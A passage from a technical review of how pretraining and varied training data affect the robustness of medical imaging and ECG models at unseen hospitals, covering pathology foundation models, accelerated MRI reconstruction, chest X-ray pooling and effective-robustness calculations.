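| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

A small weight on stain colour improves accuracy at both the training hospitals and the new one. Above 0.2, any increase in the weight that improves accuracy at the training hospitals lowers it at the new one. Ordinary training uses data only from the training hospitals, so it moves the weight towards 0.8.

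#### Did earlier studies miss it?

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies didn't find falling lines because they sampled models too narrowly. Researchers usually compare many architectures, but these can learn much the same solutions, and pooling them can hide a trend within each one. To show this, Teney and colleagues replotted their own results, keeping only the ordinary last layers trained for ten passes and putting all ten original networks on one plot. The result was a vertical line instead of falling ones, like the plot that Wenzel and colleagues had published.

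That is a good argument for plotting models by training run and training length, but the experiment is weaker evidence of a large trade-off in ordinary medical models. The ordinary last layers had such similar internal accuracy that a hospital could hardly use it to choose between them. The wider pattern depends on models that nobody would train for normal use. Teney and colleagues chose the penalty strength and number of copies for these models because they gave a wide range of internal accuracy. The experiment therefore shows which solutions the features allow, but not which ones developers usually get.

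The way the benchmark divides its patches may also contribute to the apparent trade-off. If the internal patches come from the training slides, a last layer can raise its internal accuracy by learning quirks of those slides. Longer training might then lower accuracy even on new slides from the same three hospitals, in which case part of the trade-off would be ordinary overfitting. Nobody seems to have checked this.

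Teney and colleagues also used ordinary training methods, without the diversity penalty, on five other datasets and found inverse relations between internal and external accuracy to some extent in four. In two of them, choosing the training pass with the best internal score clearly meant giving up external accuracy. Researchers have also reported inverse relations in chest X-rays.

The choice of checkpoint can bias a comparison of pretrained models. If a developer stops the pretrained network early and trains the from-scratch network for much longer, the pretrained network's advantage at external sites may come from the stopping point rather than pretraining.

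### Pretrained models with each hospital left out

Testing a model at a single external hospital can't show how it does at others. In *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology* (2023), Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues left out each of Camelyon17's five hospitals in turn and trained on the other four. Their sample was much smaller than the WILDS version, with about 3,000 patches from each hospital except hospital 2, which had about 2,000.

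The table gives external accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and for the same design pretrained on ImageNet. Neither model used altered training images. The last two columns show the advantage of pretraining in accuracy points and on the probit scale, with the probit values calculated from the same scores.

| Hospital left out | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | Advantage, points | Advantage, probit units |
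|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.0% | 98.8% | 5.7 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 89.2% | 96.0% | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 94.4% | 9.5 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 91.1% | 96.7% | 5.6 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 81.1% | 90.5% | 9.5 | 0.43 |

The pretrained network scored higher at every hospital. Its advantage in percentage points was greatest at hospitals 3 and 5, whose slides have the most unusual colours, but this may only reflect the lower scores there, which left more room for improvement. On the probit scale the pattern disappears, and the advantage at hospital 5 is the smallest of the five. The larger gains in points are therefore weak evidence that pretraining protects against colour shifts.

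These scores can't show whether the advantage is effective robustness. With so few training patches, the from-scratch network probably had lower internal accuracy too, and two networks are too few to establish the line relating internal to external accuracy.

The choice of pretraining data mattered most at hospital 5. Sikaroudi and colleagues tested two more versions of ResNet-18, both pretrained on very large collections of web photographs but by different methods. Their accuracies were within about 2.5 points of each other at the other four hospitals. At hospital 5, one version reached 96.6% and 97.2% in its two runs, while the other reached only 83.9% and 89.7%, below the network with plain ImageNet pretraining.

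KimiaNet, a larger network pretrained on tissue slides, had the best average, at 97.2% without altered training images and 98.1% with them. It also differs from the ResNets in architecture, so pretraining on tissue slides may not explain its whole advantage. When Sikaroudi and colleagues trained only its last layer, its average fell to about 91% without altered images, above the from-scratch network but below every fully fine-tuned one.

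The altered images had their stain, colour and sharpness randomly changed during training. When hospital 3 or 5 was left out, training on these images raised every pretrained network's external accuracy and lowered its internal accuracy. With hospital 5 left out, KimiaNet trained on altered images had the worst internal accuracy and the best external accuracy, so anyone choosing by internal accuracy would have rejected the best model for that hospital. This inverse relation is more relevant to ordinary practice than the one between retrained last layers, because it involves full networks and a common training technique. But it compares two ways of training, and doesn't show that external accuracy falls as internal accuracy rises among networks trained in the same way.

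In a broader study, *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks with 3 to 600 million parameters on Camelyon17 and four collections of photographs and artwork. More reassuringly, internal and external accuracy correlated strongly once internal accuracy was high enough. Larger networks and larger pretraining datasets generally did better externally, and the Camelyon17 results matched the general trends.

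This doesn't necessarily contradict the R² of 0.05 that Miller and colleagues found for pretrained networks. Naganuma and colleagues included newer and much larger networks, and they chose each network's training settings by internal validation accuracy. Stopping training by internal validation also raised R² to 0.77 for from-scratch networks. Carefully tuned networks may follow a trend that networks trained to a fixed end point don't. Naganuma and colleagues included no from-scratch networks, so their trend can't serve as the baseline for measuring what pretraining adds.

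### Comparing models without a line

When no usable line relates internal to external accuracy, the best remaining evidence is a direct comparison of external accuracy at matched internal accuracy, with many runs and more than one external hospital. The number of runs matters a lot on a task like this. If external accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing ten pretrained runs with ten from-scratch runs gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points for the difference in average accuracy. Forty of each would narrow it to about ±4.5. Reporting the worst runs as well as the average is also useful, because a hospital installs a single trained network, which may perform well below the average.

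Researchers can also look inside the models for likely causes of failure. In pathology, they have mostly measured how strongly a model's features reveal which hospital a slide came from, or how much its predictions change with the stain.

### How strongly features reveal the hospital

Most newer pathology systems use a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides, to turn each patch into a list of features for a small classifier. If a patch's nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features, mostly come from the same hospital regardless of tissue type, the features strongly reflect which hospital the patch came from.

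de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, turned this into a score called the robustness index. For each patch, they find the 50 nearest neighbours and add up the results over all patches:

robustness index = neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

A neighbour can count in both totals. If 30 of a patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its hospital, the value for that patch alone would be 30/40, or 0.75. Higher values mean that biology matters more relative to the hospital.

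Ten foundation models were tested on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive, covering five cancer types and five tissue sources. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. For four of the other models, the table shows how accurately simple classifiers predicted either the cancer type or the hospital from the model's features.

| Model | Robustness index | Accuracy for cancer type | Accuracy for hospital |
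|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.830 | 0.993 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.829 | 0.987 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.713 | 0.956 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.754 | 0.960 |

Of these four models, the one with the lowest index has the highest accuracy for cancer type. This is internal accuracy, because all five hospitals supplied both training and test patches. De Jong and colleagues question whether it would carry over to a new hospital, but they didn't test the models on one.

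Their error analysis gives a more direct reason for concern, because it shows that the hospital signal contributed to wrong answers, at least for a nearest-neighbour classifier. When such a classifier confuses breast with colon tissue, about 20% of the misleading neighbours should come from the patch's own hospital if the hospital doesn't matter. For the closest misleading neighbours in Phikon-v2, the share was above 95%.

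The index is unsafe to use alone, because a high score is desirable only if the features are also accurate. In this dataset, two randomly chosen patches share a cancer type 21% of the time and a hospital 21% of the time. Features made of random numbers would therefore score about 1.0, higher than every model except Virchow2, despite being useless for diagnosis.

A larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covered 20 foundation models, 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, simple classifiers could identify the source hospital from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy, and every model had robustness deficits. Larger models with more varied training data did best, as did those also trained on text reports.

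On the Camelyon slides in the comparison, Phikon-v2's features separated the patches first by hospital, while Virchow2's separated them first into tumour and normal tissue. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that patch's hospital with healthy tissue. A classifier can learn this shortcut only if the hospital predicts the label in its training data. If each hospital supplies the same proportion of tumours, the features may still encode the hospital, but using that information helps the classifier much less.

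The scores in this comparison ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, but they use a revised index and are not comparable with the earlier scores. *croma*, a software package for such measures, describes the revised index as a count of favourable against unfavourable neighbours. It also offers newer versions that account for how close those neighbours are.

#### A strong signal can accompany good accuracy

A weaker hospital signal doesn't guarantee better results on unfamiliar tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) tested seven foundation models on prostate cancer grading by training a simple classifier on eight slides and testing it on the ninth. It also measured how well a patch's source slide could be predicted from the features.

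| Model | Accuracy for identifying the slide | Grading accuracy on an unseen slide |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.807 | 0.508 |
| Virchow2 | 0.810 | 0.472 |
| UNI | 0.846 | 0.519 |
| Phikon | 0.846 | 0.477 |
| UNI2 | 0.850 | 0.476 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.850 | 0.472 |
| HistoEncoder | 0.903 | 0.597 |

HistoEncoder had the strongest slide signal and the best accuracy on unseen slides. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two is about +0.7, although one might expect it to be negative. This result depends entirely on HistoEncoder. Without it, the correlation is about −0.2, which is not meaningful with only six models. HistoEncoder was trained specifically on prostate tissue, which could strengthen both the useful features and the slide-specific ones. All nine slides came from one hospital, so the experiment is weak evidence about how models perform at a new hospital. It does show that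 a model can carry a strong signal about the source of an image and still be the best choice.

Reducing the hospital signal doesn't have to lower accuracy either. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a training method that raised the average revised index of ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their results on other pathology benchmarks. Because accuracy rose along with the index, the result doesn't show whether a model with a weaker hospital signal does better at a new hospital than an equally accurate model with a stronger signal.

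### A staining simulation on 306 models

In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) changed the stain by computer while keeping the patients the same. This removes differences in case mix, which an ordinary external test can't do. H&E stands for hematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes that give most pathology slides their purple and pink colours.

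Schoenpflug and colleagues used a method that estimates how much of each dye is at every pixel and what colour each dye has on that slide. The method can make the dyes stronger or weaker, or replace their colours with those from another laboratory, then rebuild the image with the tissue structure unchanged. The target values came from real slides stained in 11 ways and scanned on seven machines. The researchers simulated four conditions: strong dyes, weak dyes, dyes of similar colour and dyes of distinct colour.

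They tested 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours, in 738 patients with colorectal cancer. They had trained 300 of these classifiers on TCGA slides using features from three foundation models, and the other six were public models. For each model, they recorded the AUC under a reference staining condition and the difference between its highest and lowest AUC across that condition and the four simulated ones. This difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

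The correlation between the reference AUC and this range was −0.28, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.17. Schoenpflug and colleagues call the range "robustness", although a larger range means a less robust model. The negative correlation therefore means that models with a higher AUC tended to vary slightly less with the stain, so there was no trade-off between AUC and stability on average. But the reference AUC accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the range, so a developer who wants a stable model has to measure stability separately.

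Even this weak relation may come partly from the use of raw AUCs, since the same probit shift lowers a better model's AUC by fewer points. A shift of 0.1 would lower an AUC of 0.80 by 2.9 points but one of 0.90 by 1.9. Repeating the analysis on probit-scaled AUCs would show how much of the correlation remains.

The 306 models also provide less evidence than 306 independent models would, since 300 of them share one training collection and three sets of features. If one foundation model happened to give both higher AUCs and steadier results, that alone could produce a negative correlation across all 306.

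The correlation also can't serve as the baseline for measuring effective robustness. The 738 patients came from a different collection than the 300 classifiers' training data, so their reference AUC was already an external score. The analysis relates external performance under one stain to its stability under other stains in the same patients. It doesn't show whether internal performance predicts external performance, and without from-scratch models it can't show what pretraining adds.

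A simulated stain also leaves out other differences between hospitals, such as how technicians cut the tissue and which patients the hospitals treat. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* instead used controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours. Several of the seven models tested, particularly UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were encouragingly robust, especially when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. For a hospital that can't find a model with proven external accuracy, adding a few such slides may be an easier precaution than searching for the foundation model with the weakest hospital signal.

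## Whether more varied training data adds robustness: MRI, chest X-ray and ECG experiments

On Camelyon17, internal accuracy predicts external accuracy too poorly for effective robustness to mean much. The measure suits magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) better because internal and external image quality are linearly related. Lin and Heckel (2023), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, used this relationship to test whether varied training data makes networks more robust. Taori and colleagues had found that large, varied datasets only sometimes helped ImageNet models.

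### How accelerated MRI works

An MRI scanner records the spatial frequencies of an image, from broad shapes to fine detail, and a computer converts them into a picture. Recording all of them is slow. In accelerated MRI the scanner records only some, often a quarter, and software has to work out the rest. The measurement from receiver coil i is

yᵢ = M F Sᵢ x + noise

Here x is the true image, Sᵢ describes how sensitive the coil is to each part of the body, F is the Fourier transform, and M is a mask that keeps only the recorded frequencies. Many different images fit the same incomplete measurement, so the software needs an assumption about what scans look like, which a trained network learns from earlier scans.

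Researchers test a reconstruction method by deleting most of the frequencies from complete scans, reconstructing images from the rest, and comparing them with the images from the full scans. The usual score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM measures image quality rather than diagnostic accuracy, so a reconstruction with a high score can still fail to show a small tear in a knee.

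### Trained and untrained methods lose similar amounts

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four kinds of reconstruction at 4-fold acceleration. Two were trained networks, the U-net and the more elaborate VarNet, each in five sizes. The third was an untrained network, which starts from random weights and is fitted to one scan at a time. The fourth was ℓ1-minimisation, a classical method for finding the simplest image consistent with the measurements. The last two are not trained on other patients' scans, but researchers still have to tune a few settings on a dataset.

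To test a change of knee dataset, Darestani and colleagues trained or tuned every method on fastMRI, the largest public collection of raw MRI data, and tested it on 18 knee scans from Stanford. The Stanford slices are noisier because they are 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. To test a change of anatomy, they trained on knees and tested on 100 brain images, then trained on brains and tested on 100 knee images. They also selected, from 995 fastMRI knee images, the 100 that a separate network reconstructed worst.

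Every method got worse under all three shifts, and by a similar amount. The paper plots the scores rather than listing them, but it describes external SSIM as a linear function of internal SSIM and says the best method internally was usually also the best externally.

If every ordinary method drops by the same amount c, the baseline is β(x) = x − c, and effective robustness is c minus a model's drop. A smaller drop would then be evidence of real robustness, unlike on the photograph benchmarks, where the drop shrinks as accuracy rises.

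Methods with no training can also perform worse after a shift. Darestani and colleagues attribute this to the methods' tuned settings, but an example from Lin and Heckel suggests that harder images can matter far more. Lin and Heckel ran ℓ1-minimisation on two sets of 100 knee images that differed in contrast and scanner. With the setting tuned for the first set, SSIM was 0.792 on that set and 0.602 on the second. Retuning for the second set raised its score only to 0.609. The wrong setting therefore explains 0.007 of the 0.190 drop, and the images themselves explain the other 0.183.

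Brains have the reverse effect because they are easier to reconstruct than knees. In *Open World MRI Reconstruction with Bias-Calibrated Adaptation* (2026), filling the missing frequencies with zeros gives an SSIM of 0.691 on knees and 0.785 on brains at 8-fold acceleration. As with the easier Rhode Island X-rays, this difference can hide the loss caused by training on other data. Darestani and colleagues' main anatomy plot avoids this problem by comparing each method with a version trained or tuned on the target anatomy, so the similar losses it shows are not drops from internal to external performance.

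The equality also needs qualifying. VarNet initially did especially badly on the Stanford scans because their frequency resolution was different, and Darestani and colleagues corrected for this by hand before comparing the methods. After training on knees, both trained networks also produced false stripes in some brain images, while the untrained network was steadier.

*Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested methods on knee scans with a different contrast and found clearly unequal losses in performance. A trained variational network deteriorated, while total variation, a classical method, still gave good results. Training itself wasn't the problem, because the paper's best new model also learns from data and beat total variation by about 0.45 decibels. The new scans were noisier, which makes the scores harder to compare.

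### Measuring robustness with three lines

Lin and Heckel wanted to separate the effect of training data from that of network design. They trained several architectures on each of three training sets and fitted a line for each set:

1. **Best single source.** They trained a U-net on each available source and kept the source that gave the best result on the target data. Models trained on this source form the baseline line.
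2. **Varied sources.** These models trained on all the available sources, including the best one, but on no target data.
3. **Varied sources plus target data.** These models had already seen the target distribution in training, so they show roughly what an ideally robust model could achieve.

Every model was tested on the same two datasets, the best single source and the target. At a given internal SSIM, the gap between the first and third lines measures the severity of the shift, and the gap between the first and second measures the effective robustness that varied data adds. Suppose the three lines give external scores of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.89 at the same internal score (invented numbers). The shift then lowers the external score by 0.05, and varied training recovers 0.03 of that.

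| Shift | Varied sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Six sets of knee scans with different contrasts and scanners | Eight sets of brain scans |
| Contrast | Five sets of brain scans with FLAIR or T1-type contrast | Brain scans with T2 contrast |
| Field strength | Seven sets of knee and brain scans from 1.5-tesla scanners | Knee and brain scans from 3-tesla scanners |

In all three cases, the line for models trained on varied sources lay above the baseline but below the line for models that had seen target data. More varied training data therefore added effective robustness but removed only part of the external-site drop.

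Lin and Heckel found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on acceleration. They trained U-nets on knee scans at 2-, 4-, 8- or 16-fold acceleration, or at all four, and tested them at 3-fold. The best single-acceleration model scored 0.906, the mixed model 0.912, and a model trained at 3-fold 0.921. The mixed model therefore closed 0.006 of the 0.015 gap between the other two, or 40%. Its internal scores were within 0.001 of the specialised models', so higher internal performance can't explain the gain.

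The design has some strengths. Choosing the best single source with the help of target data gives the baseline an advantage that a developer wouldn't normally have. Each source supplied 2,048 training images, so six sources supplied 12,288, but Lin and Heckel also trained models on a quarter of the images. Comparing the lines can therefore separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, provided that more data of the same kind only moves a model along its line.

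The internal test is less neutral because it comes from the best single source, on which the baseline models specialise. If training on varied data had lowered the score on that source, it would have made the models look more robust than they were, for the reason Shi and colleagues give. Lin and Heckel's other experiments make such a drop unlikely. One network trained on two kinds of scan did about as well on each as a network specialised for it, even when the total number of images was halved.

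Some kinds of variety did not improve robustness. Networks trained on about 4,500 brain images without abnormalities reconstructed abnormal areas as well as networks also trained on 2,500 images with abnormalities. For VarNet, both versions scored about 0.948 in small abnormal areas. Lin and Heckel suggest that reconstruction depends on local patterns, which healthy tissue also contains. Leaving a disease out of the training data might matter far more for a network that has to recognise it.

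### Training on thirteen datasets

Lin and Heckel then trained large networks on 13 datasets with 413,000 image slices and tested them on four other datasets. The table shows VarNet's scores on LPIPS, which measures how different two images are and agrees better with radiologists' ratings than SSIM does. Lower scores are better. The last column, calculated from these scores, shows how much of the gap between the better fastMRI network and the locally trained one was closed by training on varied data.

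| Test dataset | Better of two fastMRI networks | Trained on 13 datasets | Trained on the test source | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-359, side-view brain slices | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| NYU, knees | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| M4Raw GRE, low-field brain scans | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

On fastMRI, the 13-dataset network matched the specialised ones, scoring 0.210 against 0.209 on knees and 0.206 each on brains, so better internal performance does not explain its external advantage. But that advantage varies widely, and on the NYU and M4Raw scans it is small enough to be noise. The network did better on M4Raw by a separate measure of artefacts, closing 44% of the gap.

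The largest gain is on side-view slices from CC-359, a collection of 67 people, but this is hardly an external test. The 13 training datasets include front-view and top-down slices from the same collection, so the test slices come from a scanner already represented in training and perhaps from some of the same patients. The other three test sets also resemble the training data, which includes other Stanford scans, fastMRI scans from NYU, and M4Raw brain scans with different contrasts. These results are good evidence that varied training data helps with new views and contrasts, but much weaker evidence that it helps at a hospital that contributed no training data.

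#### Similarity between training and test images

Varied training may work because a wider range of images is more likely to include something close to the target. To check this, Lin and Heckel used CLIP to turn image patches into lists of features, found the most similar training patch for each test patch, and averaged the similarities. Training sets with higher average similarity gave better external reconstructions.

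This agrees with the Gaussian account, in which training data that shows the direction of a shift raises a model above the line. It also means that varied training data helps partly because it is more likely to include images like those at the external site, so even many varied datasets could be of little use to a hospital whose scans resemble none of them.

Lin, Krainovic and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI With Data Filtering*, found that similarity between the overall distributions of training and test images predicted internal quality well but external quality only weakly. Replacing 1% of an unrelated training set with target images could greatly improve results on the target, even though it barely brought the overall distributions closer. A few training images very similar to the target may therefore help more than a general resemblance between the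 two sets.

### Long training and fine-tuning can undo the gain

A network can also lose robustness during training. Lin and Heckel trained a U-net on brain scans for 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it on knees. Quality rose on both at first, but after about epoch 15 it fell on knees while still improving slightly on brains. The same happened with VarNet and a vision transformer, and changing the optimiser didn't prevent it. Lin and Heckel call this distributional overfitting and recommend stopping training when internal gains become marginal.

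These experiments vary the training data for the task itself, so they are indirect evidence about pretraining. A pretrained model is usually trained on varied data first, then fine-tuned on narrower data for the medical task.

In an additional experiment closer to that situation, Lin and Heckel took the networks trained on 13 datasets and fine-tuned them on one of the four test datasets. Each network improved on that dataset and got worse on the others. Narrow fine-tuning removed some of the benefit of pretraining even though both stages used the same reconstruction task, which is an unusually favourable setup. The robustness gained by pretraining on many hospitals may therefore not survive fine-tuning on one.

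### Later MRI work

Training on more data from more sources isn't always better, even in MRI. Lin, Krainovic and colleagues pooled data from 18 public sources and built 48 test sets, 21 internal and 27 external. They trained one VarNet on 120,000 slices and another on the 40,000 most similar to a set of validation images. Image quality is given as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

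| Training data | Internal quality | External quality |
|---|---|---|
| All 120,000 slices | 39.25 | 40.57 |
| The 40,000 selected slices, with the most relevant ones used more often | 40.05 | 41.03 |

The smaller set improved both scores, with gains on 46 of the 48 test sets. The external gain of 0.46 decibels is smaller than the internal gain of 0.80, and Lin and colleagues did not fit a baseline line, so the result doesn't show added effective robustness. Scores are also higher on the external sets throughout, presumably because their images are easier.

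Data selection helped most when relevant data was scarce. The largest gains came from including more scans of the kind the network would have to reconstruct. A hospital with some data of its own could do this without assembling a huge collection.

Varied training data did help with another common change, voxel size. In *Resolution-Robust 3D MRI Reconstruction with 2D Diffusion Priors* (2024), training on several resolutions worked better than elaborate methods for converting between resolutions. But according to *MosaicMRI* (2026), which introduces a varied collection of muscle and bone scans, earlier public datasets are either large but limited to a few body parts or varied but small.

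Other groups have changed the method instead of the training set. *UEPS* (2026) reconstructs each receiver coil's image separately, so it does not need to estimate the coils' sensitivities on unfamiliar scans. Image quality stayed about the same on internal data and improved on external data, which is the pattern expected of real robustness. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) reports that learning which frequencies to record also helps when test data differ from training data.

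Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, adapted networks to each new scan and nearly eliminated the drop in performance from training on different data for four distribution shifts. Lin and Heckel point out that this takes a lot of computation. For a hospital that has the computing power, though, it may be more dependable than hoping that someone else's training data covers its scanner.

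### Adding a second hospital's chest X-rays

In chest radiography, extra training data can make a model worse even when it comes from a hospital where the model will be tested. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public datasets: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. They trained one DenseNet on X-rays from one hospital and another on those X-rays plus a second hospital's, then tested both models on combined data from the two hospitals. They made 108 comparisons, covering 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels.

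Compton and colleagues split the test patients into four groups, diseased and healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. The table shows how often this worst-group accuracy was lower than with training data from one hospital. "Balanced" means that they removed cases, usually healthy ones, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals.

| Training data from two hospitals | Comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell |
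|---|---|
| All cases | 43% |
| Same total size as the single-hospital set | 51% |
| Balanced | 27% |
| Balanced, same total size | 16% |

If the extra data had no effect, performance would fall by chance in about half the comparisons, so a fall in 43% doesn't prove that the data is harmful. That share is still surprisingly high, because the data came from one of the two test hospitals and should have helped. The large improvement from balancing is stronger evidence of harm.

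Compton and colleagues attribute the falls in worst-group accuracy to a shortcut. In their data, 26% of CheXpert patients have edema (fluid in the lungs), against 1.2% of PadChest patients. A network trained on both can improve its score by recognising the hospital and predicting edema more readily for CheXpert patients. This helps with CheXpert patients who have edema and PadChest patients who don't, and hurts the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the patients whom such a shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the rest.

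Networks can also easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. One network distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy using only an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of each image.

A threshold effect probably contributes too. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare can make a network less likely to predict disease for any patient, and worst-group accuracy fell most when the added hospital had a much lower prevalence. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16 at the chosen threshold, and a different threshold might have changed many of the comparisons.

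Balancing is only a partial remedy. It improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but it beat single-hospital training in only 33 of them. Where the second hospital had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discards data.

This study contradicts the MRI results less directly than it may seem to, because the second hospital supplied training data and so was no longer external to the two-hospital model, and nobody tested the models at a third hospital. The experiment shows a danger of pooling task data, but because all the networks started from ImageNet weights, it can't show whether pretraining itself adds robustness.

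### Pooling heart recordings for pretraining

Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) did study pretraining, though with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical signals rather than images. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, they pretrained networks on 5.2 million recordings from four cohorts: BIDMC and Vanderbilt in the United States, CODE in Brazil and Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai.

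They used contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give two recordings from one patient similar features and recordings from different patients different ones. For a pair of recordings i and j from the same patient, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ)]

Here z is a recording's list of features, sim measures similarity, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The sum runs over the other recordings in the batch, the group the network processes at one time. The loss is low when the matching pair is much more similar than the other pairs.

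Pooling the cohorts improved internal results. When Khattak and colleagues trained and tested small prediction networks within the same cohort, the pooled features gave an average error of 7.86 years for age and an AUC of 0.955 for sex, compared with 8.19 years and 0.942 for the best single-cohort features. The pool was also several times larger than any single cohort, so its variety may not explain all of the improvement.

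For the external test, they trained the prediction networks only on BIDMC and compared two versions of the pooled pretraining. One mixed recordings from all cohorts in each batch, and the other drew each batch from a single cohort.

| Test cohort | In the pretraining data? | Age error, mixed batches | Age error, single-cohort batches | Sex AUC, mixed batches | Sex AUC, single-cohort batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
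| BIDMC (internal) | Yes, other recordings | 7.9 years | 7.8 years | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| CODE | Yes | 24.2 | 8.0 | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| Shanghai | Yes | 14.3 | 7.4 | 0.659 | 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | No | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| PTB-XL, Germany | No | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

The two versions have almost the same internal performance, so their external scores can be compared directly. With mixed batches, the model predicted sex in the CODE cohort only slightly better than guessing. Using single-cohort batches restored nearly all of the lost performance.

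A plausible reason is that, in a mixed batch, the network can separate many patients just by recognising their cohort or recording device. When all the patients in a batch come from the same cohort, recognising the cohort doesn't help. A plot of the network's features showed clusters for different cohorts, and two clusters within CODE for its two types of device. A prediction network trained on the BIDMC cluster may therefore receive quite different features from other cohorts.

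Strangely, the failures occurred in two cohorts used in pretraining, and not in the two that were new to the network. Perhaps it had learned to separate only the cohorts in its pretraining data, but Khattak and colleagues didn't test this. UK Biobank's low age error is easier to explain because most of its participants are similar in age.

Khattak and colleagues conclude that combining cohorts reduces external generalisation. Their external test doesn't quite establish that, because it includes no network pretrained on a single cohort. It does show that mixing cohorts within batches performs much worse than keeping them apart. The team also kept the pretrained features fixed, and fine-tuning might have changed the result.

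### Why varied data helps in one case and hurts in another

The effect of more varied training data most likely depends on whether recognising the source helps a network with its training task. In MRI reconstruction, the network must produce a detailed image, and knowing the scanner reveals little about a patient's anatomy. In the chest X-ray experiment, knowing the hospital helped the network predict the disease, and in the ECG experiment, knowing the cohort helped it tell patients apart. More varied data did harm in both of these experiments, but results improved when researchers made the source less useful, by balancing the disease across hospitals or separating the batches by cohort.

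The number of sources and the choice of score may matter too. A shortcut based on two hospitals is simpler to learn than one based on thirteen. Lin and Heckel report average image quality, which could hide a decline in one group of scans. Compton and colleagues looked for such declines. They cite work by Zech and colleagues in which training on two hospitals raised average accuracy and AUC on a mixed test set. The hospital shortcut can raise the score on such a test set because the hospital predicts the disease there too.

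A three-way comparison could settle much of the question of whether more varied pretraining data makes imaging models more robust. Researchers would pretrain one network on scans from a single hospital and another on the same number of scans from many hospitals, then fine-tune both on identical task data. Models trained from scratch would serve as the baseline. Testing all of them at a hospital absent from every training stage would show how much robustness pretraining adds and how much of that comes from the variety of the data.

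## Judging published comparisons of pretrained and from-scratch medical models

Few medical imaging papers include enough comparison models to fit a baseline. Most give internal and external scores for a pretrained model and one or two alternatives, then conclude that pretraining improves robustness. Readers can't calculate effective robustness from so few models, but they can roughly estimate how much of the external gain the higher internal score would explain.

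### A rough estimate from four scores

The estimate uses the internal and external scores of a pretrained model and of the same architecture trained from scratch. It assumes that the new hospital lowers every ordinary model's score by the same amount on the probit scale, so the baseline is a line with a slope of one that passes through the from-scratch model.

The supplement to *nnFoundation* gives average Dice scores of 0.849 internally and 0.749 externally for a pretrained convolutional neural network (CNN). The same CNN trained from scratch scored 0.824 and 0.704. The calculation has three steps:

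1. On the probit scale, the from-scratch CNN's scores are 0.931 and 0.536, a loss of 0.395 at the new site.
2. The pretrained CNN's internal score is 1.032 on that scale. Subtracting 0.395 leaves 0.637, which converts back to an expected external Dice of 0.738.
3. The expected external gain is therefore 0.738 − 0.704, or 0.034. The actual gain is 0.045, which leaves 0.011.

On this assumption, higher internal performance explains about three-quarters of the external gain. The remaining 0.011 is an estimate of effective robustness, and it changes a lot with the assumed line:

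| Assumption | Expected external Dice | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|
| Probit line with a slope of 0.7 | 0.728 | +0.021 |
| The same drop in Dice for every model | 0.729 | +0.020 |
| Probit line with a slope of 1 | 0.738 | +0.011 |
| Probit line with a slope of 1.33 | 0.749 | 0 |
| Slope of 1, with the main text's internal averages | 0.754 | −0.005 |

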